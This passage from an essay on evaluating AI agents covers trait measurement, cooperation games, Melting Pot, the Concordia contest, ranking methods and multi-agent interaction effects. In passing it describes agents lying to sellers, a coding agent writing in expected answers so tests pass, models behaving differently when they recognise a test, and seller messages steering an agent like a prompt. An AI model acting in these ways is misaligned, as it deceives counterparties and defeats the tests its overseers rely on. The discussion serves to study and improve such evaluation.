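The demand-based predictor was also well calibrated. Its probabilities differed from actual success rates by about 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

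This is a practical case of Goodman's riddle. All three predictors learned from the same answers, and on familiar tasks the fine-tuned model did as well as the demand levels, with the embeddings not far behind. On new benchmarks, however, the patterns the embeddings had picked up were useless, and for GPT-4o they predicted the wrong way (0.398). Results on familiar tasks gave little warning of this. Testers found out which description of the questions was projectible, meaning that it carried over to new cases, by holding back whole benchmarks.

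With an AUROC of 0.747, the predictor still puts about one pair in four in the wrong order. On new tasks, AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, an early reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues blame the drop on gaps in the range of demands that their questions cover and a shortage of very hard questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the accuracy on new tasks as about 88%, but this appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar ones.

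For agents that deal with others, the more serious gap is that only around 300 of the questions require much modelling of other minds, and few of the benchmarks involve any back-and-forth. A model might correctly answer a written question about what a seller believes and still misjudge a seller who is trying to mislead it. The 15 models are also old, and the scales would need harder levels to measure current ones. Still, a model's results on some tasks did help to predict its results on tasks from elsewhere, which is encouraging because testers want to make this kind of inference.

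### Do people have traits?

Dispositions other than skills are harder to identify, and psychologists have argued for decades about how far people have them. Walter Mischel started the modern dispute in 1968 with *Personality and Assessment*. He reviewed many studies and found that people's behaviour in one situation correlated only weakly with their behaviour in another, with coefficients seldom above 0.3. For instance, a child who cheated in one kind of test was only slightly more likely than other children to cheat in a different setting. If honesty were a broad trait, one would expect much more consistency.

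Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers should compare people's average behaviour over many occasions rather than their behaviour on single ones. A long exam can be a good measure of what a student knows even though any one question is a poor measure. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour over more occasions, the averages became highly stable.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that a person's behaviour on occasion j is Xⱼ = T + Eⱼ, where T is a lasting tendency and Eⱼ is everything peculiar to that occasion. Scale the total variance to 1. If the Eⱼ are independent of T and of each other, the correlation r between two occasions equals the variance of T. In an average over k occasions, the variance of T remains r, but the variance of the rest shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

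R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, and R is called the reliability of the average. With r = 0.2 and k = 20,

R = (20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4 / 4.8 ≈ 0.83.

So a correlation that looks negligible between single occasions is compatible with a very dependable average. It is tempting to conclude that Epstein won the argument, but the same model also gives the correlation between the average of 20 occasions and a single new one:

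r / √(r + (1 − r)/k) = 0.2 / √0.24 ≈ 0.41.

This correlation never exceeds √0.2, or about 0.45, however many occasions are averaged. Mischel was right that single acts are hard to predict from a person's record, but long-run tendencies are not, as Epstein argued. The first section drew the same distinction between forecasting an agent's next act and forecasting how often it acts a certain way.

The formula also assumes that all the occasions come from the same range of situations. Suppose T has two parts, one with variance 0.05 that a person carries into every setting and one with variance 0.15 that is specific to the setting observed. Twenty occasions in that setting still give a reliability of 0.83. But if a second setting has its own independent part of the same size, the averages of 20 occasions in each setting correlate at only 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21. With unlimited observations in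 both settings, the correlation would rise to just 0.25. Reliability is therefore no evidence of external validity, since more tests of the same kind can make a measurement almost perfectly repeatable without making it much better at predicting behavior in other settings.

Mischel's later work with Yuichi Shoda, set out as a theory in 1995, described people by how their behavior changes with the situation. Observers at a children's summer camp recorded how aggressive each child was in different situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult told them off. Two children with similar overall levels of aggression could have quite different patterns. One might lash out when teased but accept a telling-off, while the other did the reverse. Many of these patterns stayed fairly stable over the summer. Mischel and Shoda called them if-then profiles and treated them as part of the child's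 personality.

Testers can draw up the same kind of profile for an agent. The purchasing agent lies mainly to sellers who lied first. A second agent that lied in 3% of negotiations regardless of how the seller behaved would get the same overall score in the original tests. In a market where half the sellers lie first, the second agent would still lie in 3% of negotiations, but the purchasing agent's rate would rise to 11%.

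The analogy with people is limited. A correlation between settings compares individuals, so it can be low simply because they are all alike. If every agent on the market were scrupulously honest, their honesty scores would not correlate between settings, yet each agent would be easy to predict. Agents are also much easier to test repeatedly than people, so noise is a small problem, but testing them in an unrepresentative range of situations is as serious a problem as it is with children.

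### Framing and cooperation games

Many experiments on whether language-model agents cooperate use a few classic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Such games appeal to testers because the payoffs define S precisely and it is easy to count how often an agent cooperates.

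An agent may sort situations differently from its testers. In 2023, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari had language models play several games like the prisoner's dilemma with different cover stories, including business dealings and friendship. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story and showed little grasp of the payoffs. Suppose a model like this cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma 90% of the time when the instructions call the other player a partner and 40% when they call it a rival. "Cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas" would then describe its disposition badly, because the model would be treating two games with identical payoffs as different kinds of situation.

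Agents newer than GPT-3.5 are still sensitive to how choices are presented. Cherep and colleagues describe an experiment in which software alters a website's pages before a shopping agent sees them. This lets researchers change a price, a rating or a nudge (a small change in presentation that steers a choice without removing any option) while leaving the rest of the page alone. State-of-the-art agents responded far more strongly than human shoppers to everything the researchers varied. Some of this may be desirable, since a shopping agent should take price into account. Strong responses to nudges are more worrying, because sellers control the presentation.

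The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, gives several reasons to doubt that cooperation in simple games predicts cooperation elsewhere. The games leave out most of what makes real dealings complicated, but if researchers add the complications, it becomes hard to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its ability to reason. The best-known games probably also appear in the training data, so a model may reproduce what people usually write about them. And an agent may cooperate only because it fails to see that defecting would pay. A more capable successor might see it, and the earlier result would then have been false reassurance. (A model that recognises a test may also behave differently for that reason.)

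The foundation proposes studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, such as altruism, spite, trustworthiness and the ability to judge whether others are trustworthy. Researchers would establish how each property affects the outcome of interactions between agents, then measure how much of that property a given agent has. In one experiment the foundation cites, agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

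This programme is attractive because testers can measure one property in many ways and so aggregate over a wider range of situations. But it replaces one inference with two, and the prediction can fail if either the agent's level of the property or the property's effect on outcomes changes between the laboratory and the market. The foundation notes that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. It also admits that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties, and suggests using simulated scenarios to check predictions based on them. That seems the right role for games, since a wrong prediction about a game reveals a gap in the list of properties.

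### Self-described traits and conduct

Testers would save a lot of work if they could learn an agent's dispositions by asking it. Psychologists measure human personality largely with questionnaires, and language models readily fill them in. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers predict behaviour. Twelve instruction-tuned models completed two standard questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits and one on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model gave its view on a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

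Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. The largest Qwen model reached 82%, but most of the other large models were indistinguishable from chance.

Comparing models with people in this way is open to question, because a trait could reliably predict a model's behaviour but in a different direction than it does in people. The low share of significant associations is harder to dismiss. But Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, over repeated runs with different prompts and settings, and if a model describes itself in much the same way every time, there is little variation from which to predict its behaviour.

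*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses both of these worries. Its researchers turned individual questionnaire statements into scenarios and checked whether a model's choices matched its own rating of the statement. They examined each model separately and also compared models with one another. Self-ratings predicted behaviour poorly, and for several traits, higher ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

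Training seems to make models' self-descriptions more consistent without linking them to behavior. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave more consistent answers to personality questionnaires than the same models before tuning, and that their traits correlated with one another more as people's do. But when the researchers told models to adopt an agreeable persona, the models' agreeableness scores rose sharply while their sycophancy hardly changed. Consistent answers to questions about honesty are therefore good evidence of how a model will answer such questions, but weak evidence of what it will tell a seller.

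### Tests of behaviour

Cherep and colleagues argue that testers should study what agents do, and they explain formally why success scores cannot replace behavioural tests. Let M(π) be the score of policy π, and let φ(π) be the property that matters, such as whether the agent cuts corners. If two policies have the same M but a different φ, then φ cannot be inferred from M. In their example, two coding agents both make a program pass its tests, but one repairs the underlying fault while the other writes in the expected answers for the failing cases. A behavioural test adds a measurement, B(π), that differs whenever φ does. In this example, B might use the size and structure of the edits.

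Some of these tests vary the situation. A customer-service agent that offers an immediate refund may satisfy every test customer, but testers can vary the complaint to see whether it responds in the same way to easy and difficult ones. If it does, it is probably following a script. Cherep and colleagues also suggest checking whether an agent that is cautious when it shops is cautious when it invests. This helps testers find out how wide S is in the conditional. Much of this is still a research agenda, and they say it needs automated methods for working out an agent's strategy from its actions.

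Researchers have made some progress in measuring propensities on common scales. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether propensities, such as risk aversion and readiness to answer without knowing, improve forecasts of a model's success. They gave one predictor each question's capability demands, and gave another its demands on propensities as well. On six ordinary benchmarks, the extra information made no detectable difference when the predictor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks it had not seen, where prediction is hardest, the extra information raised the AUROC slightly, by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. The benchmarks consist of written questions, and the researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they did not test.

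In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since extended the approach to 28 propensities, including altruism, cooperativeness and competitiveness. They treat the last two as separate, since a player in a team game can score high on both. A language model wrote the battery's 8,376 multiple-choice items, each meant to distinguish between neighbouring levels of one propensity. A second model judged which levels would lead to the right answer. Its range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the items, and to within one level at each end for 83.2%. This checks only the items, and the release includes no measurements of how cooperative any model is. Researchers will also have to show that choosing the cooperative option in a written item predicts cooperation with a counterparty that responds.

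### Model, prompt and tools together

An agent's traits can depend on its instructions, tools and memory as well as on the underlying model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They used seven system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before any conversation) to push 12 models towards one end or the other of four propensities, in steps from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and propensity, the requested and measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.9. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 was extremely risk-seeking, scoring −2.79 for risk aversion, but a single paragraph of instructions could change that.

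Han and colleagues found that personas barely affect behaviour, probably because their prompts matched their tests less closely than Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' did. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues asked for a particular tendency and measured it in choices designed to reveal it, whereas Han and colleagues asked for an agreeable personality and measured something that agreeable people are supposed to do. An instruction may change the behaviour it describes without changing related behaviour. If so, a developer who tells an agent to "be honest" should not assume that it will also stop exploiting sellers' mistakes.

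Prompts don't always change a model's traits. When the researchers tried to change how introverted the models were, the correlation was only 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Nemo, an Nvidia model. So a developer can't assume that changing the prompt will change a trait, or that it will leave the trait the same.

One response is to treat the prompt and tools as part of the situation. The conditional then becomes "with this model, these instructions and these tools, in situations of kind S, the agent tends to do A". This makes the claim accurate, and a test of one copy covers every other copy with the same set-up, but the evidence strictly applies to only one configuration. A firm choosing among 5 models, 10 prompts and 8 sets of tools has 400 configurations. It could start from one and change one component at a time, which would take only 21 tests, but it would have to assume that the components'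 effects add up, and they may not, since a prompt that makes one model cautious may have no effect on another.

The tests the firm needs depend on what it has changed. If it replaces the model, the old results are at best a reason to look for the same problems in the new one. A new prompt may leave most skills intact, but the firm should measure again any propensity that matters. A new tool makes new actions possible. If an agent has never had access to the firm's bank account, its honesty in messages to sellers is only indirect evidence of how it would use that access.

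If a trait stays the same across many prompts and tools, a developer has some reason to attribute it to the model itself and to expect it in the next configuration. To find such traits, testers have to vary the set-up deliberately, as they do the sellers. Even then, the developer doesn't control everything the model reads, because sellers' messages enter the same stream of text as the firm's instructions. An agent with a memory may also carry those messages into later negotiations. A persuasive enough seller might change the agent's behaviour much as a new prompt would.

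## Testing agents with counterparties they have not met

A firm can't test its purchasing agent on every seller in the market, but it can test the agent on sellers that were not part of its training. This shows whether the agent has learned to deal with sellers in general or only with the ones it practised on. How widely the result applies depends on what the test estimates.

A counterparty population is the mix of counterparties that an agent meets, in a test or in use. If a share w(c) of them are of kind c, and policy π earns R(π, c) on average with that kind, its expected result over the population is

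R(π, w) = Σ over c of w(c) · R(π, c).

Like the rate of false claims in the first section, this is a weighted average, but over kinds of counterparty instead of situations.

Researchers who study intelligence tests arrived at this quantity well before anyone deployed language-model agents. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) suggests defining social intelligence as behaving well among other agents, which leaves open which agents and which environments to use. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, turned this into a formula. They call the list of agents that fill the places in an environment a line-up. Testers leave one place blank, put the agent under test there, and average its reward:

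Υ(π) = Σ over μ of w(μ) · Σ over i of w(i, μ) · Σ over l of w(l) · Rᵢ(μ[l ← π]).

Here μ is an environment, i is the agent's place in it, l is a line-up with that place left blank, and each w is a weight that the testers choose. Testers who choose different weights measure different things, even if they all call the result social intelligence. Only reward counts toward the score, so a friendly agent that earns little reward scores badly.

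Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also noticed a circular problem. To choose counterparties that make the test demanding, testers need to know how socially intelligent those counterparties are, but they don't yet have a test for that. One answer is to start with any population, give more weight to the agents that do well in it, and repeat.

Testers estimate the average from a sample, and the number of different counterparties usually matters more than the number of encounters. Suppose an agent's average saving varies between sellers with a standard deviation of $2, and its saving in individual negotiations with the same seller varies with a standard deviation of $3. With m sellers and k negotiations each, the variance of the overall average is 4/m + 9/(mk). A thousand negotiations spread over 10 sellers give a standard error of $0.64, and the same thousand spread over 100 sellers give $0.22.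 A million negotiations with the original 10 sellers would still give a standard error of $0.63.

### A ranking that flips

Running more tests reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the effect of which population of counterparties is chosen. That choice can reverse a comparison between two agents, as a small example shows.

Two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One agent under test plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The other agent always defects.

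| Agent under test | With an unconditional cooperator | With a tit-for-tat player | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 50 | 14 | 10 |

The 14 comes from one successful betrayal, worth 5, followed by nine rounds of mutual defection. Now take a population with a share x of unconditional cooperators, where everyone else plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat scores 30 whatever x is. Constant defection scores

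50x + 14(1 − x) = 14 + 36x,

which is more than 30 when x is greater than 4/9. If cooperators make up 30% of the test population, defection scores 24.8 and looks like the worse policy. If they make up 60%, it scores 35.6 and looks better. Both measurements are correct, and neither agent has changed.

The result also depends on how common the tested agent becomes. A single defector among cooperators gets 50 points from each of them. But if everybody adopted its policy, each player would get 10 points a game, compared with 30 if everybody played tit-for-tat.

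### Melting Pot

A car maker may not know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority among human drivers or most of the traffic. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to introduce their test suite, which covers both cases. They tested small neural networks, not language models. The networks learned by trial and error to act in simple two-dimensional worlds from coloured pixel images.

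Leibo and colleagues split each test into two parts. The substrate is the physical world, including its map, objects and rules for how things move. The background population is the other agents in it. Together they make a scenario. The agents under test are the focal population.

One of the substrates is a berry field shared by sixteen players, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the second version of the suite. Berries of a colour ripen faster the more of the field has that colour, so the players gain if they settle on one. But each player earns 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and only 1 for any other. The test runs as follows:

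1. The researchers let a group of agents train together in the field, for a billion steps each. The agents have unlimited access to the substrate and never meet the background population.
2. Separately, the designers build the background agents. They decide on a behaviour, such as planting green berries, and obtain agents that show it by training them or selecting them.
3. They mix the two groups. In one scenario, four focal agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green. The focal agents can react to what they see, but they can't train any further.
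4. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. To make scores comparable, the researchers rescale them, usually so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and an agent trained on that very scenario gets 1.

In the berry field, the four newcomers do best if they notice the local convention and plant green too. This is visitor mode, in which the background agents are the majority. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background agents, and the test is whether their ways of cooperating still work with a few strangers present. A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of one focal agent, which would immediately reveal the constant defector.

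Researchers keep the background agents out of training for the same reason they keep test images out of an image classifier's training data. Agents that train together adapt to one another's habits, and a high score with one another may reflect only that. In a game called Stag Hunt, cooperating brings a high reward but is risky if others don't join in. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's reward and others to maximise their own. In training, some of the group-minded agents did about as well as the self-interested ones. With unfamiliar counterparties, they fell much closer to the level of random play. They had only met cooperators, so they had not learned how to respond to a defector.

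This is the clearest finding from Melting Pot, but it has exceptions. In Clean Up, where players must take time off from picking berries to clean a river that everybody depends on, only agents trained for the group's reward did significantly better than random. Some groups also divided up the work during training, which made them less robust. In one substrate based on chemical reactions, a type of agent did well in training and in other scenarios but badly in universalisation mode, because some of its members had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

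The first version (2021) had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with between two and sixteen players. The second (2022) had more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. Three learning algorithms ranked differently on the two versions. The one that came last in 2021 came first in 2022, after its developers added a component for handling rewards of very different sizes. Agapiou and colleagues think this component was the main reason for its rise, but the scenarios had also changed, and they suggest the new ones may have been harder for the algorithm that dropped to last.

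These results are now mainly of historical interest, since each agent was trained from scratch on a single substrate and could not be moved to another. The method is still useful because it keeps the environment constant and changes the other agents, so if a score drops, testers can look for the cause in the new interactions. Its weak point is step 2, because the background agents are new only to the focal agents. The designers thought of each behaviour beforehand and rejected agents that failed to show it.

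### Unfamiliar teammates, including people

In one scenario of a Melting Pot cooking game, where players prepare dishes together, an agent that pressed buttons at random scored better than every trained agent. The background cooks were competent but new to the trained agents, which had learned to cook with familiar partners. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agent stayed out of the cooks' way while the trained agents interfered.

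Researchers call the general problem ad hoc teamwork. Peter Stone and colleagues described it in 2010 as cooperating with capable teammates whom the agent has never met, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. They also proposed a way to compare two candidates. Testers draw a task and a competent team at random, remove one member, and let each candidate take its place in turn. After many draws, the better candidate is the one whose teams achieved more. Both candidates get the same teammates, so neither has the advantage of a better team, but the result applies only to the set of teammates from which the testers draw.

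Zero-shot coordination is a closely related problem, in which partners must coordinate without having practiced together. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated it in 2020 with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, so if we pair them, their expected score is only 1/9. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out. If we test agents only with their training partners, the strategy that does worse with strangers gets the higher score.

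People are an especially important kind of unfamiliar partner. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues had people play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked with trained agents. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves did well together but much worse with people. Agents that had practised with a model of human play, fitted to recorded games, played better with people. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues showed that human data was not essential. They trained an agent with a varied set of artificial partners, including half-trained ones that played clumsily. People scored higher with this agent than with the alternatives and preferred playing with it.

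More recent work varies the task instead of the partner. Kunal Jha and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents which practised with a single partner across an enormous number of generated layouts coordinated better with people than agents trained by competing methods. This is surprising if we think of adapting to new partners and adapting to new environments as separate problems. A plausible reason is that habits such as keeping out of the way work in many layouts and with many partners, whereas a private convention works in only one layout.

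Still, people in these studies play a short game in which they share the agent's goal, whereas a seller on the parts market has its own interests and can talk.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, applied the Melting Pot method to agents that talk. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) published the analysis in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In Concordia, an agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens. In the five substrates, fruit merchants haggle over prices, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, and reality show contestants play games such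 as the prisoner's dilemma.

Contestants wrote the software that organises an agent's memory and decides what to ask its language model. Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so differences in score reflect the design of that software, not the budget for a larger model. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then ran the entries on 14 new ones, in resident and visitor mode. The new scenarios changed the time, place, number of players and background characters. Some of these characters were naively generous, some were stubborn and some cooperated only if others did. Most scenarios rewarded cooperation, but the organisers included a few populations that offered no good opportunity to cooperate, to check whether agents would adapt.

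The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five agents scored significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline, called the rational agent. Average scores varied widely between scenarios and were close to 90% of the maximum in one. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as needing persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

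Several participants said that their agents had scored markedly higher on the development scenarios. Smith and colleagues accept that the low scores may partly reflect overfitting to those scenarios rather than a limit on what language models can do. If so, the development scores would have misled anyone who relied on them, which is a good argument for withholding the test scenarios. The low average means little for current agents, because Gemma 2 was a small model even then and sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer.

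In a small evaluation, the organisers also tried to predict scores they had held back, using the skill labels, the substrate and whether the agent was a resident or a visitor. Overall, this worked better than guessing each agent's average score, but for some agents every method they tried did worse than that guess.

Then the finalists met each other. The five leading entries and the baseline played a further round in which they were one another's counterparties. The order changed sharply:

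| Agent | Rating on the new scenarios | Rating among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st of 26) | 1433 (6th of 6) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The designers of the first agent gave it several "expert" personalities, and it picked one to counter the others in the game. The eventual winner looked for common ground while considering its own profit. One contest can't establish that countering others works on simple characters but fails among sophisticated agents. The leading ratings in the first round were also close together. On the usual scale, a 24-point rating gap means the stronger player can expect about 53% of the available points, and Smith and colleagues warn that small differences may be noise. Other ways of combining the finalists' results put in2ai_megamind fourth instead of last, though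 all of them agreed on the top three.

### When no single order exists

The contest used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo gives each player a single number and predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two players' ratings. If A is rated above B and B above C, Elo has to predict that A will beat C.

Some sets of agents can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. In one Melting Pot substrate, players collect rocks, paper or scissors and then challenge one another, so a rock specialist beats a scissors specialist, who beats a paper specialist, who beats the rock specialist. If each plays the others equally often, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts that every match is even, although the winner of each is certain.

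A simple average also depends on who happened to enter. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and suppose that somebody enters a second, identical rock specialist. Paper now beats two of its three rivals, and scissors loses to two of its three. Averaged over all four entries, with a match against one's own copy counted as 0, paper scores 0.25, each rock scores 0 and scissors scores −0.25, so the duplicate has put paper in first place.

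*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to deal with this. The method models a game in which two people each choose an agent to enter in a match. Each may choose at random, using a mix that gives every agent a probability of being picked. The mixes are in equilibrium when neither person can gain by changing their own. If there is more than one equilibrium, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across the agents. An agent's rating is its expected result against an opponent drawn from that equilibrium mix.

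With the duplicate present, the equilibrium gives 1/6 to each rock specialist and 1/3 each to paper and scissors. Against this mix, paper wins a third of the time, loses a third and draws a third, so its rating is 0. The other ratings are also 0, just as they were without the duplicate. An agent that loses to every other agent gets no weight, so no other agent can improve its rating by beating it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that testers can include every agent and task they have, since redundant ones do no harm beyond adding to the computing bill.

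This is an advantage for a leaderboard, but a forecaster may want each copy to count separately. If half of the sellers on the parts market run on the same model, the purchasing agent will meet that model in half of its negotiations. Nash averaging would treat the copies as one seller, which removes the information about frequencies that the forecaster needs.

When the method is applied to agents and tasks, it gives the tasks the weights that an opponent would choose to make the agents look bad, and some tasks may get no weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls this adversarial task selection. If the three kinds of counterparty in the prisoner's dilemma example are the tasks, the opponent would put all the weight on constant defectors, because both agents do worst with them. Constant defection then gets a rating of 10 and tit-for-tat gets 9, and their results with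 the other two kinds of counterparty do not affect the ratings.

Nash averaging also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't true of haggling or of most dealings between agents and people. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general method and notes that earlier extensions to games with more players and partly shared interests do not guarantee that duplicates are harmless.

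Concordia's organisers instead ranked agents as in an election, using several voting rules. For the new scenarios, these rules and Elo placed the eventual winner anywhere from second to thirteenth. Some of that spread comes from noise, but the methods also measure different things, such as how many rivals an agent beats or how reliably it beats them.

### If nobody knows the population

One objection is that a deployer doesn't know w, the mix the agent will meet. New sellers arrive, and old ones replace their software. If the ranking of two agents depends on the mix, the deployer may learn very little from a score for one mix.

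The objection holds for single scores, but testers can instead report a result for each kind of counterparty, as with the separate rates of false claims to honest and lying sellers. A handful of measurements then covers every mix of those kinds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the top row of the table alone shows that tit-for-tat will average between 9 and 30 points in every such mix. Deployers also tend to know something about w from their own records. A firm that thinks 20% of its counterparties are unconditional cooperators and the rest play tit-for-tat can expect 30 points from tit-for-tat and 21.2 from constant defection. It would choose the wrong agent only if its 20% estimate were badly wrong.

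This works only for kinds of counterparty that somebody has tested, but the forecast can still hold if a small share are of unknown kinds. Suppose that 10% of the firm's counterparties are of some new kind. Each game gives a player between 0 and 50 points, so tit-for-tat will average between 27 and 32 and constant defection between 19.1 and 24.1. Tit-for-tat stays ahead however the new counterparties behave, until they make up about 15% of the population. Beyond that share, the known results are not enough to predict which strategy will score higher.

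Testers can also report the worst case. Earlier research compared programs that play Atari video games and found that one called Rainbow came top under nine voting rules. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives each program one of four grades on each game and finds that Rainbow is still the strongest if an adversary chooses the mix of games. In this example, someone choosing a program doesn't need to know the mix.

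When the typical case and the worst case favour different agents, the worst case alone is a poor guide. Constant defection beats tit-for-tat by one point in the worst case, 10 to 9, but tit-for-tat scores 16 points more than constant defection against other tit-for-tat players. There may also be a worse seller that the testers didn't think to include. For a purchasing agent, the worst case is most useful as a limit on possible damage. A firm might refuse to deploy any agent that loses $10,000 to a test seller, however rare that seller is, and then choose among the remaining agents by their expected results.

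It also matters whose scores testers report, because two agents with similar scores can leave their counterparties with very different ones. The worst-case scores of tit-for-tat and constant defection differ by only one point, but a tit-for-tat counterparty gets 30 points against tit-for-tat and 9 against constant defection. Leibo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what happens to the background population, which may indicate how an agent would affect people.

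All these calculations assume that the counterparties keep the same policies after the agent arrives, and that the agent meets them one at a time. If it deals with several at once, testers need a result for each group, not just each kind. With 20 kinds of seller and five sellers in a negotiation, there are 42,504 possible groups. Testers could run only a fraction of them and would have to estimate the rest from how the agent did with each kind separately.

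## Interaction effects: groups that behave unlike their members

The simplest way to predict a group's behavior, measuring each member separately and adding up the results, can miss losses caused by interactions between members. Suppose a firm has a purchasing agent that orders parts and a budget agent that cancels orders it considers unnecessary. When tested separately with human colleagues, each agent causes a serious loss in 1% of runs. When the two work together, serious losses occur in 20% of runs. The budget agent cancels an order, the purchasing agent sees that the parts are missing and orders them elsewhere, and the budget agent cancels the new order as a duplicate, so cancellation fees mount up until somebody notices.

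An interaction effect is the part of a joint result that is not the sum of the parties' separate effects. Write Y(A, B) for the rate of serious losses with both agents, Y(A) and Y(B) for the rates with only one of them, and Y(∅) for the baseline with neither. The interaction effect is

I(A, B) = Y(A, B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(∅).

If human staff never cause such losses on their own, the effect is 20 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 18 percentage points. If they cause them in 0.4% of runs, both separate rates include those losses. Subtracting both rates removes the losses twice, so the formula adds the 0.4-point baseline back once, and the effect is 18.4 points.

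When harm is common, the formula can show an interaction where there is none. If two agents never influence each other and cause harm in 30% and 40% of runs, together they will produce a harmful run 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% of the time. The formula gives −12 points because 58% is 12 points less than the sum of their separate rates, which counts the runs where both cause harm twice. At 1% each, the overlap is only 0.01 percentage points, so testers can ignore it.

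### Addition and correlated failure

A group can cause a lot of harm without any interaction effect. If 500 purchasing agents each cause a serious loss in 1% of runs and none affects the others, running each agent once will produce five serious losses on average. Anyone who knows the individual rate and the number of agents can predict this average.

A group of copies of one model is harder to predict because an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. Suppose 100 copies each fail in 1% of runs. An average of one copy will fail per group run, whether or not failures are independent. If they are independent, ten or more copies will fail at once less than one time in ten million. If all the copies fail on the same inputs, all 100 will fail together 1% of the time. Testers can't distinguish these cases from the overall failure rate, but they can by running the copies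 separately on the same inputs and recording which inputs make each one fail.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike copies of a model can be. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. Agents can also develop shared conventions by interacting, but copies may make the same choice before they have communicated at all.

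Similar choices can do damage when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents quickly set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. One such program would probably have done little harm by itself. This is an interaction effect as well as correlated behaviour because the harm from each agent's choice depended on how many others made it.

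Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes two ways for misbehaviour to become widespread. It can pass from one agent to another, which is an interaction effect, or many agents can react the same way to a feature of a website or codebase they all use. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because a monitor built on the same model might fail along with them.

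### Can individual tests certify a group?

A safety property composes if a group always has it when every member does. The case against certifying agents one at a time is that safety properties do not compose in general. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A test of one agent shows how it behaves with the counterparties in that test.
2. Members of a group put one another in situations that those tests did not include.
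3. In some of these situations, agents that passed their tests cause serious harm.
4. The individual results do not show which groups will do this.

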